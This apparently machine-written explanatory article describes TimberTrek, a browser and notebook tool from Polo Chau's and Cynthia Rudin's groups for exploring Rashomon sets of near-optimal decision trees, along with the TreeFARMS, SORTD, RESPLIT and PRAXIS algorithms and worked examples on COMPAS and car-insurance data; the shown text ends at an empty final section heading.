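# TimberTrek: Polo Chau and Cynthia Rudin's groups on choosing among many near-optimal decision trees

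## What a Rashomon set is and why two research groups built a tool to browse it

TimberTrek is an open-source visual tool for browsing a large collection of decision trees that fit the same data about equally well, and choosing one to use. It runs in a web browser or a computational notebook, a document in which data scientists write and run code. In *TimberTrek*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) ask how anyone should choose among thousands of models that predict about equally well. Their main example has 1,365 such trees, each of which predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years, based on records from the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016.

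Most users of machine learning never choose among near-optimal models, because a standard learning algorithm searches for the model with the best score on the data and returns only that one. The user does not learn what the second-best model looked like or how close its score was.

A decision tree is a chain of yes/no questions about a case that ends in a prediction. For example, the first question might be whether a defendant has a juvenile record. If not, the next question is whether the defendant has more than three prior offences, and if so, the tree predicts a new offence. Each end point of the tree is called a leaf. Every case reaches exactly one leaf, and all cases at a leaf get the same prediction. Sparse decision trees have few questions and leaves, so a judge or doctor can read a whole tree and remember the smallest ones.

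### The Rashomon effect

The Rashomon effect means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians had long encountered it when Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*. In the film, four people testify about a death, agreeing on the facts but giving very different accounts of what happened.

Breiman's simplest example is a regression in which the analyst wants the best equation using only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Together they use fourteen variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation, with a weight of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. An analyst who saw only one of the three would form a confident, specific idea of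 which variables matter.

When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the training data and refitted a decision tree, the new tree could look quite different from the old one but make almost the same number of errors on new cases.

For Breiman this was mainly a warning about drawing conclusions from a single model. One remedy was to average over many competing models, which makes predictions more stable but leaves the user without a readable model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her collaborators instead keep the competing models separate, list them, and let a person choose.

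### Which trees belong to the set

To list the good models one has to say what counts as good. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, do this with a penalized objective, a score for which lower is better:

Obj(t) = error rate of t + λ × number of leaves of t

The error rate is the share of training cases that tree t gets wrong. The sparsity penalty λ is a fixed charge for each leaf, and it keeps the search from rewarding large trees that have merely memorised the data. The Rashomon set then contains every tree t for which

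Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(best)

where "best" is the tree with the lowest objective and the tolerance ε fixes how far above it a tree may score. TreeFARMS, the algorithm that Xin and colleagues built, finds all the trees that meet this condition.

For example, suppose λ is 0.01, ε is 0.05, and the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 31% of cases. Its objective is 0.31 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.36, so the threshold is 1.05 × 0.36 = 0.378.

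| Tree | Error rate | Charge for leaves | Objective | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 leaves (best) | 31% | 0.05 | 0.360 | yes |
| 3 leaves | 34% | 0.03 | 0.370 | yes |
| 7 leaves | 30.5% | 0.07 | 0.375 | yes |
| 6 leaves | 32% | 0.06 | 0.380 | no |

The Rashomon set includes the three-leaf tree but excludes the six-leaf tree, which makes fewer mistakes. The seven-leaf tree makes fewer mistakes than the "best" one. So the phrase "equally accurate", which Wang and colleagues use to introduce TimberTrek, is imprecise. Trees in the set have nearly equal penalized objectives, but their error rates in this example range from 30.5% to 34%, a difference of 35 wrong predictions per thousand cases.

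Trees with the same number of leaves are nearly equal in accuracy. They carry the same penalty for size, so their error rates can differ by at most 1.8 percentage points, which is 5% of 0.36. Each leaf of difference in size allows one more point, so a three-leaf tree and a seven-leaf tree in the set could differ by as much as 5.8 points. A much smaller tree may therefore be less accurate, and anyone who prefers one should check its error rate before deciding.

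The analyst chooses ε. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems by Rudin and five co-authors, recommends making it small enough that the extra error has little practical importance, for instance well below the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data. Within that limit, the survey recommends making ε as large as possible, since a larger set leaves more models to choose from.

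The papers define ε differently. Xin and colleagues write a 5% tolerance as ε = 0.05, while Wang and colleagues write it as ε = 1.05 because they multiply the best tree's score by ε directly. Wang and colleagues also call that score the "loss", whereas Xin and colleagues use the word for the error rate alone. Putting 1.05 into the TreeFARMS formula would give a threshold of 2.05 × 0.36 = 0.738 in the example above, and a single leaf that is wrong half the time would qualify. The 2021 survey's main definition and Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, add ε to the best score instead of multiplying, so ε = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.41.

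### Whether small trees are good enough to be worth choosing from

A set of near-optimal small trees is of limited use if some complicated model predicts far better than all of them. Breiman thought this was usually the case. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and in his comparisons random forests, which take a vote among many trees, often cut the error of a single tree by a third or a half.

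Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the Rashomon effect and argues that it undermines the other half of Breiman's position, the Occam dilemma. If many complicated models do well, they fill a large region in the space of possible models. The argument assumes that each complicated model has a simple one nearby that closely approximates it, so a large enough region of good models will contain some simple ones. Rudin thinks this assumption generally holds for trees.

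Rudin also argues that noise makes the region large. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict perfectly. When data are noisy, complicated models tend to fit random quirks of the training data, so analysts switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those simpler models score about the same. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, contains enough information to identify the chair. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and limits her claim to noisy problems, mostly those with tabular data.

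Breiman's own figures partly fit this distinction. For recognising letters, the forest reduced a single tree's error from 12.4% to 3.4%. For diabetes, a noisy medical problem, the error fell from 25.3% to 24.2%. But on a small dataset of glass samples it fell from 30.4% to 22.0%, a difference that is hard to dismiss. Rudin would reply that Breiman was testing CART, his 1984 method for growing trees, which chooses one split at a time and never optimizes the tree as a whole, so a poor CART tree does not show that no good tree exists.

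More recent evidence comes from credit scoring. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO and got average test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. One optimized tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. This is a single dataset, but the organisers of the competition it came from had assumed that no readable model could match the accuracy of less readable ones.

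### The interaction bottleneck

In the textbook setting, where the data are sound and future cases resemble the training data, it does not matter which model in the set the algorithm returns. The models predict about equally well, and statistical learning theory gives no reason to prefer one model over another of equal complexity and fit.

Rudin and colleagues answer in the 2024 paper that real-world data seldom meet those conditions, because records contain errors and leave out things that experts know. An expert who can read a model will also see what is wrong with it. Rudin and colleagues report from experience, without giving a count, that users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model an algorithm gives them. A doctor may object that predicted risk falls where it ought to rise, or a lender may want a variable removed. Under the standard approach, the analyst has to turn each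 objection into a new constraint, solve a new optimization problem, and take the result back to the expert, who may well find another flaw. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck.

Their remedy is to find the whole Rashomon set once. This takes much more computation than finding the single best tree, but afterwards users only have to search a list for a tree that meets a new requirement. They do not have to know their requirements in advance, which is probably the approach's strongest advantage, since people often discover a requirement only when they see a model that violates it.

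Rudin traces the interest in readable models to a project on New York City's power grid that began in 2007. The data included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. In an August 2026 interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalled that a black-box method, one whose workings nobody can follow, recommended repairs that made no sense. The power engineers could criticise simple models and discuss them with the team, which the black box had made impossible. These discussions exposed faults in the data as well as in the models, and fixing them improved accuracy.

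In the same interview, Rudin describes the Rashomon effect as a "large sea of good models" for a dataset: "When the sea is larger, there can be more interesting fish in it." Some of these models are simpler, and some obey a constraint that the user cares about. Rudin said that students in the Duke lab are still looking for feasible ways to compute Rashomon sets because the sets help create a dialogue between people and algorithms. Rudin thinks black boxes are fine where mistakes matter little or a person can correct the output, and that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

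Nobody can read 1,365 trees one after another. The 2021 survey's open problems already included how to visualize a Rashomon set and whether an interactive tool could help a user search it. The nearest existing system, BEAMES, let users steer the choice of a model but handled only linear regression. Rudin and colleagues write in 2024 that having the full set "resolves" the interaction bottleneck. INFORMS's report on Rudin's April 2026 keynote, *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), more cautiously describes the bottleneck as shifting from optimization to the interaction between human and machine. That seems the better description, because a great deal still depends on the interface once the trees have been computed and stored.

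### Who built it

All six people who wrote the TreeFARMS paper also co-wrote the TimberTrek paper. Rui Xin, Chudi Zhong, Zhi Chen and Rudin were at Duke, Takuya Takagi was at Fujitsu Laboratories, and Margo Seltzer was at the University of British Columbia. Zijie "Jay" Wang, then a doctoral student, and Duen Horng "Polo" Chau, who runs a research group called the Polo Club of Data Science, joined them from Georgia Tech. The project page, Polo Club's *TimberTrek*, credits Wang with leading the work, and the notice of his thesis defence names Chau as his adviser (Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Jay Wang*, 2024).

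Chau came to machine learning from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. In Georgia Tech's *Faces of Research* (2022), Chau described the group's aim as combining "what people and machines do best", and explained "human-centered AI" as AI that is interpretable, fair and safe. The group builds tools that help people understand and work with very large datasets and models. When Wang won a fellowship in 2023, Chau said in Georgia Tech's *Student Named as Apple Scholar for Connecting People with Machine Learning* that easy-to-use, interactive interfaces are crucial to making machine learning "more interpretable, accessible, and reliable". These remarks are about the group's work in general, but they fit the division of labour in TimberTrek reasonably well, since Rudin's group could produce the trees and Chau's group knew how to display thousands of items on a screen.

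Wang and Chau had also worked on a related tool with other partners, from Microsoft Research, the University of Washington and the hospital system NYU Langone Health. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced an editor for generalized additive models, which give a case a separate score for each feature, such as age or temperature, and add up the scores. So a user can look at the curve for one feature and redraw it.

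Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe how a physician on their team edited a model of sepsis risk built from the records of 26,564 children. The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of 96°F and was lower at 95°F. There is no physiological reason for this, so the physician drew a straight line across the peak. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which perhaps reflected delays in treatment and could have led doctors to think that feverish children were healthier than they were. The team planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital. In a separate study, seven data scientists tried the tool and found it easy to use.

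GAM Changer and TimberTrek are both meant to align a model with its user's knowledge and values. GAM Changer lets an expert edit a single model's curves into any shape. Each edit moves the model away from the form that fitted the data, and no fixed tolerance limits how far, so the program recalculates accuracy after each change and leaves the judgement to the user. TimberTrek users choose among trees without editing them, and every tree already scores within the tolerance. A user who wants a tree outside the set has to compute a larger set or do without.

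## How every near-optimal tree is found and stored

There are far too many possible trees to find the near-optimal ones by building every tree and keeping those that score within the threshold. With only ten yes/no features, there are more than 9.3 × 10^20 trees of depth at most 4, which classify each case using at most four questions. A computer that scored a billion trees a second would need almost 30,000 years to score them all.

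TreeFARMS avoids most of this work by proving that large parts of the search space contain no tree from the Rashomon set. It then stores the remaining trees compactly, because there can still be millions.

### Discarding trees before building them

Xin and colleagues built TreeFARMS on GOSDT, an earlier solver that finds the single best sparse tree. TreeFARMS runs GOSDT twice. The first run finds the best objective, which sets the threshold. The second discards only what cannot score within that threshold, whereas GOSDT normally discards whatever cannot beat the best tree so far. Xin and colleagues also switched off two GOSDT shortcuts that never lose the best tree but could lose near-optimal ones.

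The search grows partial trees, in which some leaves are final and others are open, so that further questions may still split them. For each partial tree the program computes a lower bound on the objective:

lower bound = share of all cases that the final leaves get wrong + λ × current number of leaves

The lower bound for a partial tree is the score it would get if its open leaves made no mistakes. Adding questions cannot lower this score, because they add leaves and do not correct mistakes in the leaves that are already final. If the lower bound exceeds the threshold, the program can safely drop the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

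Open leaves can rarely be perfect, though, because defendants with identical records may behave differently. In any group of identical cases, a tree misclassifies at least as many as are in the minority. Counting these unavoidable mistakes in the open leaves raises the bound, which rules out more trees.

In the earlier worked example, λ was 0.01 and the threshold was 0.378. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and a partial tree has two final leaves and two open ones. The final leaves get 320 cases wrong, so the basic bound is 0.32 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.36 and the program keeps the partial tree. But suppose 60 defendants in the open leaves have identical features and 25 of them reoffended. Any tree gets at least 25 of the 60 wrong, which raises the bound to 0.385, so the program discards the partial tree and all its extensions. If only ten of the 60 had reoffended, the bound would be 0.37 and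 the tree itself might belong to the set. The search would still stop there, because one more question would add a leaf and raise the bound to 0.38.

### Storing the trees that remain

GOSDT divides the search into subproblems, each of which is to find good subtrees for the group of cases that reach a certain point in a tree. Different sequences of questions often lead to the same group, so GOSDT solves each subproblem once and reuses the answer.

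After the second run, TreeFARMS works down from the whole dataset through the surviving subproblems. For each one, it checks whether a single leaf is good enough. Then it tries splitting the data on every question, finds the good subtrees on both sides, and keeps the pairs whose scores total no more than the limit.

The program stores subtrees together if they cover the same cases and have the same score. This saves a lot of memory, because a thousand training cases allow only about a thousand different error rates, while the set may contain millions of trees. Xin and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.40 in which the first question divides the data in half. The left half has five good subtrees: a leaf that scores 0.30, two subtrees that score 0.20 and two that score 0.10. The right half has a leaf that scores 0.20 and two subtrees that score 0.10. These make 15 possible trees,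 but the program only has to add six pairs of scores.

| Left score | Right score | Total | Number of trees | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 4 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 | yes |

The 14 trees in the set have only three different totals, so three entries at the top level are enough. Each entry points to subtrees that other entries can share.

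Some sets are too large to hold in memory. On the COMPAS dataset, a λ of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% give 10^12 trees. For these, each entry in the store also records how many trees it represents. The program draws a random number between one and the total, then uses the counts to find the tree with that number. Every tree is equally likely to be chosen, and the program doesn't have to list the others.

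### How large the sets are

Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with four other ways of producing many good trees, giving each about the same running time. BART, a Bayesian method, draws trees at random, favouring those that are more probable given the data. The other three fitted random forests, CART trees or GOSDT's optimal trees to many random subsets of the data.

On Monk2, a small benchmark with 169 cases, TreeFARMS found about 10^8 trees in 46 seconds. BART found 488 distinct trees and other methods found about 20,000, but most of these trees scored too poorly to belong to the near-optimal set. On COMPAS, TreeFARMS finished in three seconds and found about 87,500 members of the set per second, compared with 69 for random forests, the best alternative. Before TreeFARMS, researchers couldn't measure how little of the set such sampling finds.

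The number of near-optimal trees varies widely between datasets. The search on the FICO credit data took more than an hour and found about 81,000 trees, while a dataset of votes in the US Congress gave only one, even at a tolerance of 15%. Rudin attributes large sets to noisy data, but noise does not explain the large set for Monk2, where the label follows an exact rule: it is 1 if exactly two of six attributes have the value 1. Small trees express this rule poorly, which is probably why so many of them do about equally well.

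The analyst's settings matter just as much. With a λ of 0.01 and a tolerance (ε) of 10%, the COMPAS set has about 265,000 trees, compared with 10^12 at the looser setting above. The 1,365 trees in TimberTrek's main example therefore depend on the analyst's choice of λ and ε as well as on the data.

A complete set can also answer questions about changes to the data. Breiman had found that removing 2 or 3% of the cases could produce a quite different tree. Xin and colleagues proved that the best tree for the reduced data is already in the original set if the tolerance is at least

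2 × share of cases removed ÷ best objective

If the best objective is 0.36, removing 1% of the cases requires a tolerance of 5.6%, and removing 3% requires 16.7%. So an expert who distrusts a few records can look for the replacement tree in the existing list, but removing more than a few would require a much longer list.

### How much the good trees rely on a variable

Analysts often measure a variable's importance by scrambling its values and seeing how much worse a model predicts, but the result applies only to that model. Model class reliance, which Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in 2019, gives the range of a variable's importance across all the good models.

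For each tree, TreeFARMS swaps the variable's values between the first and second halves of the dataset and divides the new objective by the old one. If the tree does not use the variable, the ratio is 1. If the swap raises a five-leaf tree's error rate from 31% to 45%, the ratio is (0.45 + 0.05) ÷ (0.31 + 0.05), or about 1.39. The range runs from the lowest ratio in the set to the highest.

On COMPAS, the features that describe prior offences generally had high maximum importance, so some good trees rely on them heavily, though others may hardly use them. On a survey about whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar, two features recording how often they went to bars had high minimum importance as well, so every good tree relies on them. Four of the twelve COMPAS features describe prior offences (none, one, two to three, more than three), and a tree can probably use one in place of another,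 so a low minimum for one of them would not show that a tree can ignore a defendant's record altogether. Xin and colleagues also warn against reading the trees as causal.

A random quarter of the trees was usually enough to recover the full set's range, although the lowest and highest values are the hardest to estimate from a sample.

### Faster algorithms

TreeFARMS needs the tolerance in advance. If the analyst sets it too high, the program may run out of memory, and if it is stopped early, the best trees may not be among those found. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves this with SORTD, an exact algorithm that produces the trees in order, best first. At each question, SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side. If the left scores are 0.10 and 0.40 and the right scores are 0.10 and 0.32, the best three totals are 0.20,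 0.42 and 0.50, in that order. SORTD works out each total only when it needs it, so the analyst can ask for the best thousand trees and stop.

In tests on 30 datasets, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used about a tenth of the memory. To check whether a short list of trees is enough to judge which variables matter, Arslan and colleagues compared the five most important variables in the best 100 trees with those in the best 10,000. On 26 of 29 datasets, the overlap was at least 0.8, where 1 means the same five. The full ranking of variables was less stable and met their standard for close agreement on only 17 datasets.

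Rudin and Seltzer's groups have turned to approximation. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, observed that choosing questions greedily, one at a time, does the most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. Their algorithm RESPLIT searches thoroughly for the upper part of each tree, judging each candidate by how well it performs when the rest is filled in greedily, then uses TreeFARMS to find small subtrees for the lower part. This cut the time for a variable-importance analysis of COMPAS from 152 seconds to 18. All 27 trees it returned for COMPAS belonged to the true set of near-optimal trees. On a spam dataset only 60% did, though most of the others came close.

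*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRAXIS, which uses a fast stand-in solver to build a reasonably good subtree on each side of every possible question. If the two subtrees' scores add up to more than the threshold, PRAXIS drops the question. It can lose near-optimal trees this way, because better subtrees may exist. TreeFARMS avoids this by comparing the threshold with the best conceivable score.

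For example, suppose the best subtrees on the two sides of a question score 0.180 and 0.195. Their total, 0.375, is within a threshold of 0.378. If the stand-in solver finds only subtrees that score 0.180 and 0.200, the total is 0.380, which is over the threshold, and PRAXIS misses the tree. To miss fewer trees, PRAXIS searches one side again with a looser limit whenever it finds a better subtree than expected on the other.

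The gain is that PRAXIS spends no time on parts of the search that turn out to be empty, because it follows a question only after finding at least one tree that qualifies. Its running time grows at most in proportion to

number of trees returned × n × k³ × d³

where n is the number of cases, k the number of features and d the maximum depth. This is polynomial work per tree, whereas TreeFARMS, SORTD and RESPLIT can need exponential time per tree in the worst case. Heile and colleagues ran all four with a tolerance of 3% and a maximum depth of 5, allowing 90 hours and 200 GB of memory:

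| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s | 7 s | 12 s | 0.09 s |
| Taxi tips | 1.2 million | 27 | 13 s | 365 s | 32 s | 1.2 s |
| Customer churn | 5,000 | 472 | not finished | 34 hours | 43 min | 35 s |
| Particle collisions | 11 million | 84 | not finished | not finished | not finished | 40 min |

SORTD was no faster than TreeFARMS on the taxi data. On the churn data, PRAXIS used 0.3 GB of memory and SORTD used 22 GB, but PRAXIS needed more than SORTD on one artificial dataset, 29 GB compared with 4.5 GB. None of the trees RESPLIT found for the churn data were within the tolerance, and PRAXIS found more than a million trees that beat RESPLIT's best.

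### What an incomplete list leaves out

Every tree that PRAXIS returns meets the set limit, so the only risk is that some are missing. In the main experiments, it recovered more than 98% of the trees on average for every dataset where the full set was known, and usually all of them. Across a wider range of settings, average recovery was lower on a few datasets, at about 89% on Monk2 and 92% on a heart-disease dataset. Both are small enough for an exact algorithm. Most of the missing trees scored close to the limit, so a user who cares mainly about accuracy loses little.

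Missing trees may matter more to a user who is looking for some other property. If a doctor filters a complete list for trees that avoid a certain blood test and finds none, no such tree exists within the tolerance, but the algorithm may have missed one if the list is incomplete. The range of a variable's importance may also be too narrow, because the tree with the minimum or maximum may be missing. The missing trees contain subtrees that the stand-in solver failed to match, probably because some questions are useful only in combination, so they are not a random sample.

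Exact algorithms can also miss trees. Heile and colleagues found that TreeFARMS and SORTD sometimes give different results on the same data, and they believe this happens because SORTD merges questions that divide the training cases identically. For example, if the people in the training data with 16 years of education are exactly those who earn at least $70,000, SORTD keeps only one of the two questions. Trees that differ only in which of these questions they use make the same predictions on the training data, but a lender may have good reason to prefer one variable to the other.

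All four algorithms also require the analyst to fix the yes/no questions beforehand. If the list contains "younger than 26" but not "younger than 30", no tree can split at 30. *ArborEnum* (2026) presents an exact algorithm that uses the original numbers, and its experiments show that coarse cut-offs can miss many trees and even important variables. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) instead represents the set without listing its trees, which is of little help to someone who wants to read them.

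TreeFARMS takes seconds on data as small as the twelve-feature version of COMPAS, so there is little reason to accept an incomplete list. With hundreds of features, PRAXIS may be the only practical way to get a list. If its search returns no trees, it is worth running it again with a looser limit or a stronger stand-in solver.

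## How TimberTrek shows, filters and compares the trees

TreeFARMS produces a list of trees. TimberTrek displays the list as a searchable diagram and shows the full structure of any tree the user picks. Wang and colleagues based the design on a review of earlier research on interpretable machine learning, and presented the tool at the visualization conference IEEE VIS in October 2022.

Two older tools, TreePOD and a system by Padua and colleagues, also help people choose a decision tree. Their users adjust the settings of a tree-growing algorithm and see which trees it produces, so a user who doesn't find a suitable tree can't tell whether one exists. TimberTrek starts from the complete set of near-optimal trees, so when a search finds nothing, the user learns that no tree in that set meets their criteria.

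### From decision paths to rings

TimberTrek first cuts every tree into decision paths, one for each leaf. A path is a rule such as "if the defendant has no juvenile record and more than three prior offences, predict a new offence". The 1,365 COMPAS trees give 5,384 paths, or about four per tree.

The program then merges the paths into a trie, or prefix tree, which stores the shared beginning of several sequences only once. Suppose a second tree contains the rule "if the defendant has no juvenile record and is under 26, predict a new offence". Both rules start with the same condition, so they share a branch that forks at the second condition. The end of each path links to a tree that contains the rule. A tree with four leaves therefore appears in four places, and a user can reach it through any of its rules.

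TimberTrek draws the trie as a Sunburst, a diagram made of concentric rings.

| Part of the diagram | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ring | Position in the path, with the first condition in the innermost ring |
| Sector of a ring | One condition, such as "more than three prior offences" |
| Size of a sector | Number of trees below it in the trie |
| Hue | The feature, such as age or prior offences |
| Lightness | The range of that feature, such as none, one, or more than three |
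| Grey sector | The end of a path, linked to a tree |

If half the trees start with a question about prior offences, the sectors for that feature fill about half of the innermost ring. Sectors for the same feature sit next to each other.

The full diagram is too fine to read at its outer edge. If it is 1,000 pixels across, the edge is about 3,100 pixels long, which leaves little more than half a pixel for each of the 5,384 paths. So users zoom in by clicking a sector, which becomes the new centre of a diagram showing only the paths that continue from it. They can also choose how many rings to display. Pointing at a grey sector shows a small drawing of its tree, with the selected rule highlighted.

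### Filtering, comparing and saving trees

A search panel lets users narrow the set without following the rings. It has sliders for accuracy and for the number of training cases in a tree's smallest leaf, and checkboxes for the tree's height and the features it uses. The smallest leaf matters because a prediction based on few cases is unreliable. If a leaf holds ten defendants, a different outcome for one of them changes its error rate by ten percentage points.

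Clicking a grey sector opens a window with the whole tree. Users can open several windows and drag them side by side. More accurate leaves have more solid colours. A switch changes the width of each node to match the share of training cases that reach it, so the tree looks like a set of funnels. Two trees with the same number of questions can look very different in this view, because one may divide the cases fairly evenly while the other uses a question that affects very few of them.

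Users can bookmark a tree and write down why they chose it. They can then export the bookmarked trees with these comments and load the trees with a companion software package. Wang and colleagues hope the comments will help auditors who check a model before an organisation uses it. Written reasons are especially useful because readers can't tell from the scores alone why someone preferred one near-optimal tree to another.

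On their project page, Wang and colleagues explain how to generate a Rashomon set in a notebook and upload it to the web version as a file of decision paths.

### Choosing a tree to inform bail decisions

Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with two scenarios that combine real data with hypothetical users. In the first, a data scientist called Mei wants a transparent and fair model to inform bail decisions. She loads the 1,365 COMPAS trees, which all score within 5% of the best one.

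The innermost ring shows that more than half the trees start with prior offences. Mei searches for trees that never use prior offences and finds none. The variable-importance ranges had left open whether any tree in this set could do without the feature, because they treated each range of prior offences separately. With a looser tolerance or another kind of model, it might still be possible to leave the feature out.

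Mei also notices that many of the trees use age or sex, which she considers problematic for bail decisions. She filters out every tree that uses either, leaving 33, or 2.4% of the set, which is few enough to look at one by one. She chooses Tree 681, which is accurate and small enough to memorise, and adds a comment to record why. The filter does not test whether leaving out age and sex makes a model fair.

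### Choosing a tree for car insurance

In the second scenario, a developer called Robaire works for a car insurance company that requires models that are easy to explain. He uses the Car Evaluation dataset to predict whether a car is acceptable. The Rashomon set has 911 trees with a median accuracy of 0.92. About half start with the number of people the car can carry and the rest with its safety score.

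Robaire opens two copies of TimberTrek in the same notebook, using floating cells that stay in view, and displays one group of trees in each. He finds that almost all the trees use both features in their first two questions and then differ. To keep the model simple and avoid fitting quirks of the data, he picks two trees that use only these two features. Because these trees are small, he should compare their accuracy with the median before using them.

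Wang and colleagues give a sparsity penalty (λ) of 0.15 for this set, which appears to be a misprint. About 70% of the cars belong to one class, so a single leaf that predicts this class for every car would score 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. The best tree can score no higher than that, so with the printed tolerance of 1.5%, the threshold could be at most 0.457. A tree with two questions has at least three leaves, which add 0.45 to its score, and with 8% of cases wrong it would score at least 0.53. The trees that Robaire looks at therefore could not be in the set. A λ of 0.015 would fit the description better, since the single leaf would then score 0.315 and a four-leaf tree with 92% accuracy would score 0.14.

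### Reading the size and position of a sector

Mei infers from the large sectors for prior offences that this feature is important, and from the small sectors for sex that sex is not. Wang and colleagues encourage this reading and note that it matches an earlier study of COMPAS. But a sector's size measures the number of trees, not how much their predictions depend on the feature. A tree counts the same whether a condition affects twenty defendants or thousands. Measuring dependence requires a test like the value swap in TreeFARMS.

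The count also depends on how the analyst prepared the data. Prior offences are coded as several yes/no questions and sex as only one, so there are more ways to build a tree that uses prior offences than one that uses sex.

The innermost ring is particularly easy to misread, because a tree's first question isn't necessarily its most powerful one. TreeFARMS scores each tree as a whole, and the same questions would often work just as well in a different order. Wang and colleagues cite the 1984 book on CART when they have Mei reason that the first question is the most powerful, which is a sensible assumption for CART because it picks the best single question first.

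Robaire's data probably contain examples of different trees that make the same predictions. Suppose one tree rejects every car that carries only two people, then every remaining car with low safety, and accepts the rest. A second tree checks safety first and then the number of people. Both trees accept the same cars, but they start with different conditions, so TimberTrek puts them in different parts of the Sunburst. Robaire might compare them carefully before noticing that they make the same predictions. The user can therefore have fewer real alternatives than there are trees in the set, and the tool would be easier to use if it grouped trees with identical predictions.

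### What the filters leave out

In *Interactive Decision Tree Creation and Enhancement with Complete Visualization for Explainable Modeling* (2023), Kovalerchuk, Dunn and colleagues welcome TimberTrek for showing alternatives that most software hides, but object that users can select trees only by accuracy, size of the smallest leaf, height and features. A doctor may accept lower overall accuracy in exchange for fewer malignant tumours classified as benign, and TimberTrek has no filter for that. They add that people often discover such a preference only while studying a tree in detail.

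A data scientist can partly work around this. Rudin and colleagues point out that a simple loop over the Rashomon set finds the trees that meet any further requirement, and the user could then load only those into TimberTrek. A doctor who does not program would have to ask for help, which brings back part of the interaction bottleneck. The set also leaves out any tree that scores outside the tolerance, even if it misses the fewest tumours.

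Kovalerchuk and colleagues' tool draws individual cases as lines through a tree. Users can see which cases lie close to a cut-off, move the cut-off, and watch the classifications change. They suggest choosing a tree in TimberTrek and then adjusting it in their tool. However, an adjusted tree may no longer belong to the Rashomon set, so the user would have to check its score again.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype also handles only two classes and does not work well for trees with many levels or features, because people can distinguish only a limited number of colours. They argue that a tree has to be small to be interpretable. This is a good answer for levels, but only a partial one for features. Even if each tree uses only four features, different trees can use different ones, and the diagram needs a colour for every feature used anywhere in the set. The argument also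 doesn't help with problems that have three or more classes, where a small tree can still be readable.

### How many trees people can explore

In their 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore even a Rashomon set of "hundreds of millions of models" if the models are "organized effectively". The TimberTrek screenshot beside this passage shows 1,365 trees. Wang and colleagues had described sets of hundreds to tens of thousands.

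The inner rings would look much the same for a hundred million trees, since they show only proportions, but individual trees would be harder to reach. Mei's filter left 33 trees, or 2.4% of the set. The same share of a hundred million would be 2.4 million, and Mei would need to add many more requirements before she could read the remaining trees. The program would also have to load about 400 million paths. It could display a random sample instead, but then a search that found nothing would no longer prove that no suitable tree exists. The claim may be right for users with very specific requirements, but neither paper tests it.

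The TimberTrek paper reports no user study, so there is no direct evidence that people find better trees, or find them faster, with it than with a sortable table. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the tool to study how people choose among models that are about equally accurate.

### Comparing trees by performance

*VAR* (Iin, 2025) describes a later web application that plots each tree as a point. The user chooses a measure for each axis, such as accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, and a third for the colour, such as the number of leaves. This makes it easy to see which trees do well on two measures at once, whereas TimberTrek groups trees by the questions they use.

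The idea came from developers who already had a Rashomon set and wanted to know which trees would still perform well when some values were missing. Iin met them 18 times over nine months and changed the design in response. The first version coloured the whole background by estimating values between the points. This helps users spot broad patterns, but most of the background contains no trees, so the colours there are guesses. A second version colours only the points.

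Iin tried VAR on trees that TreeFARMS had found for the FICO and COMPAS data. Some trees with good training scores did much worse on test data. Trees with few leaves were less accurate on the training data, but some of them did well on the test data. This matters for TimberTrek's users too, because a tree's training score determines whether it enters the Rashomon set. They should check a tree on new data before adopting it.

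Five experts who compared VAR with their usual numerical methods liked it. They said it was quick to adjust and revealed patterns they would otherwise have missed, but complained that points overlapped and that they could not view several plots side by side. Three of the five came from Iin's university, and the evaluation did not measure whether the experts chose better trees. The developers planned a larger study with about 20 users.

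### How people choose among near-equal models

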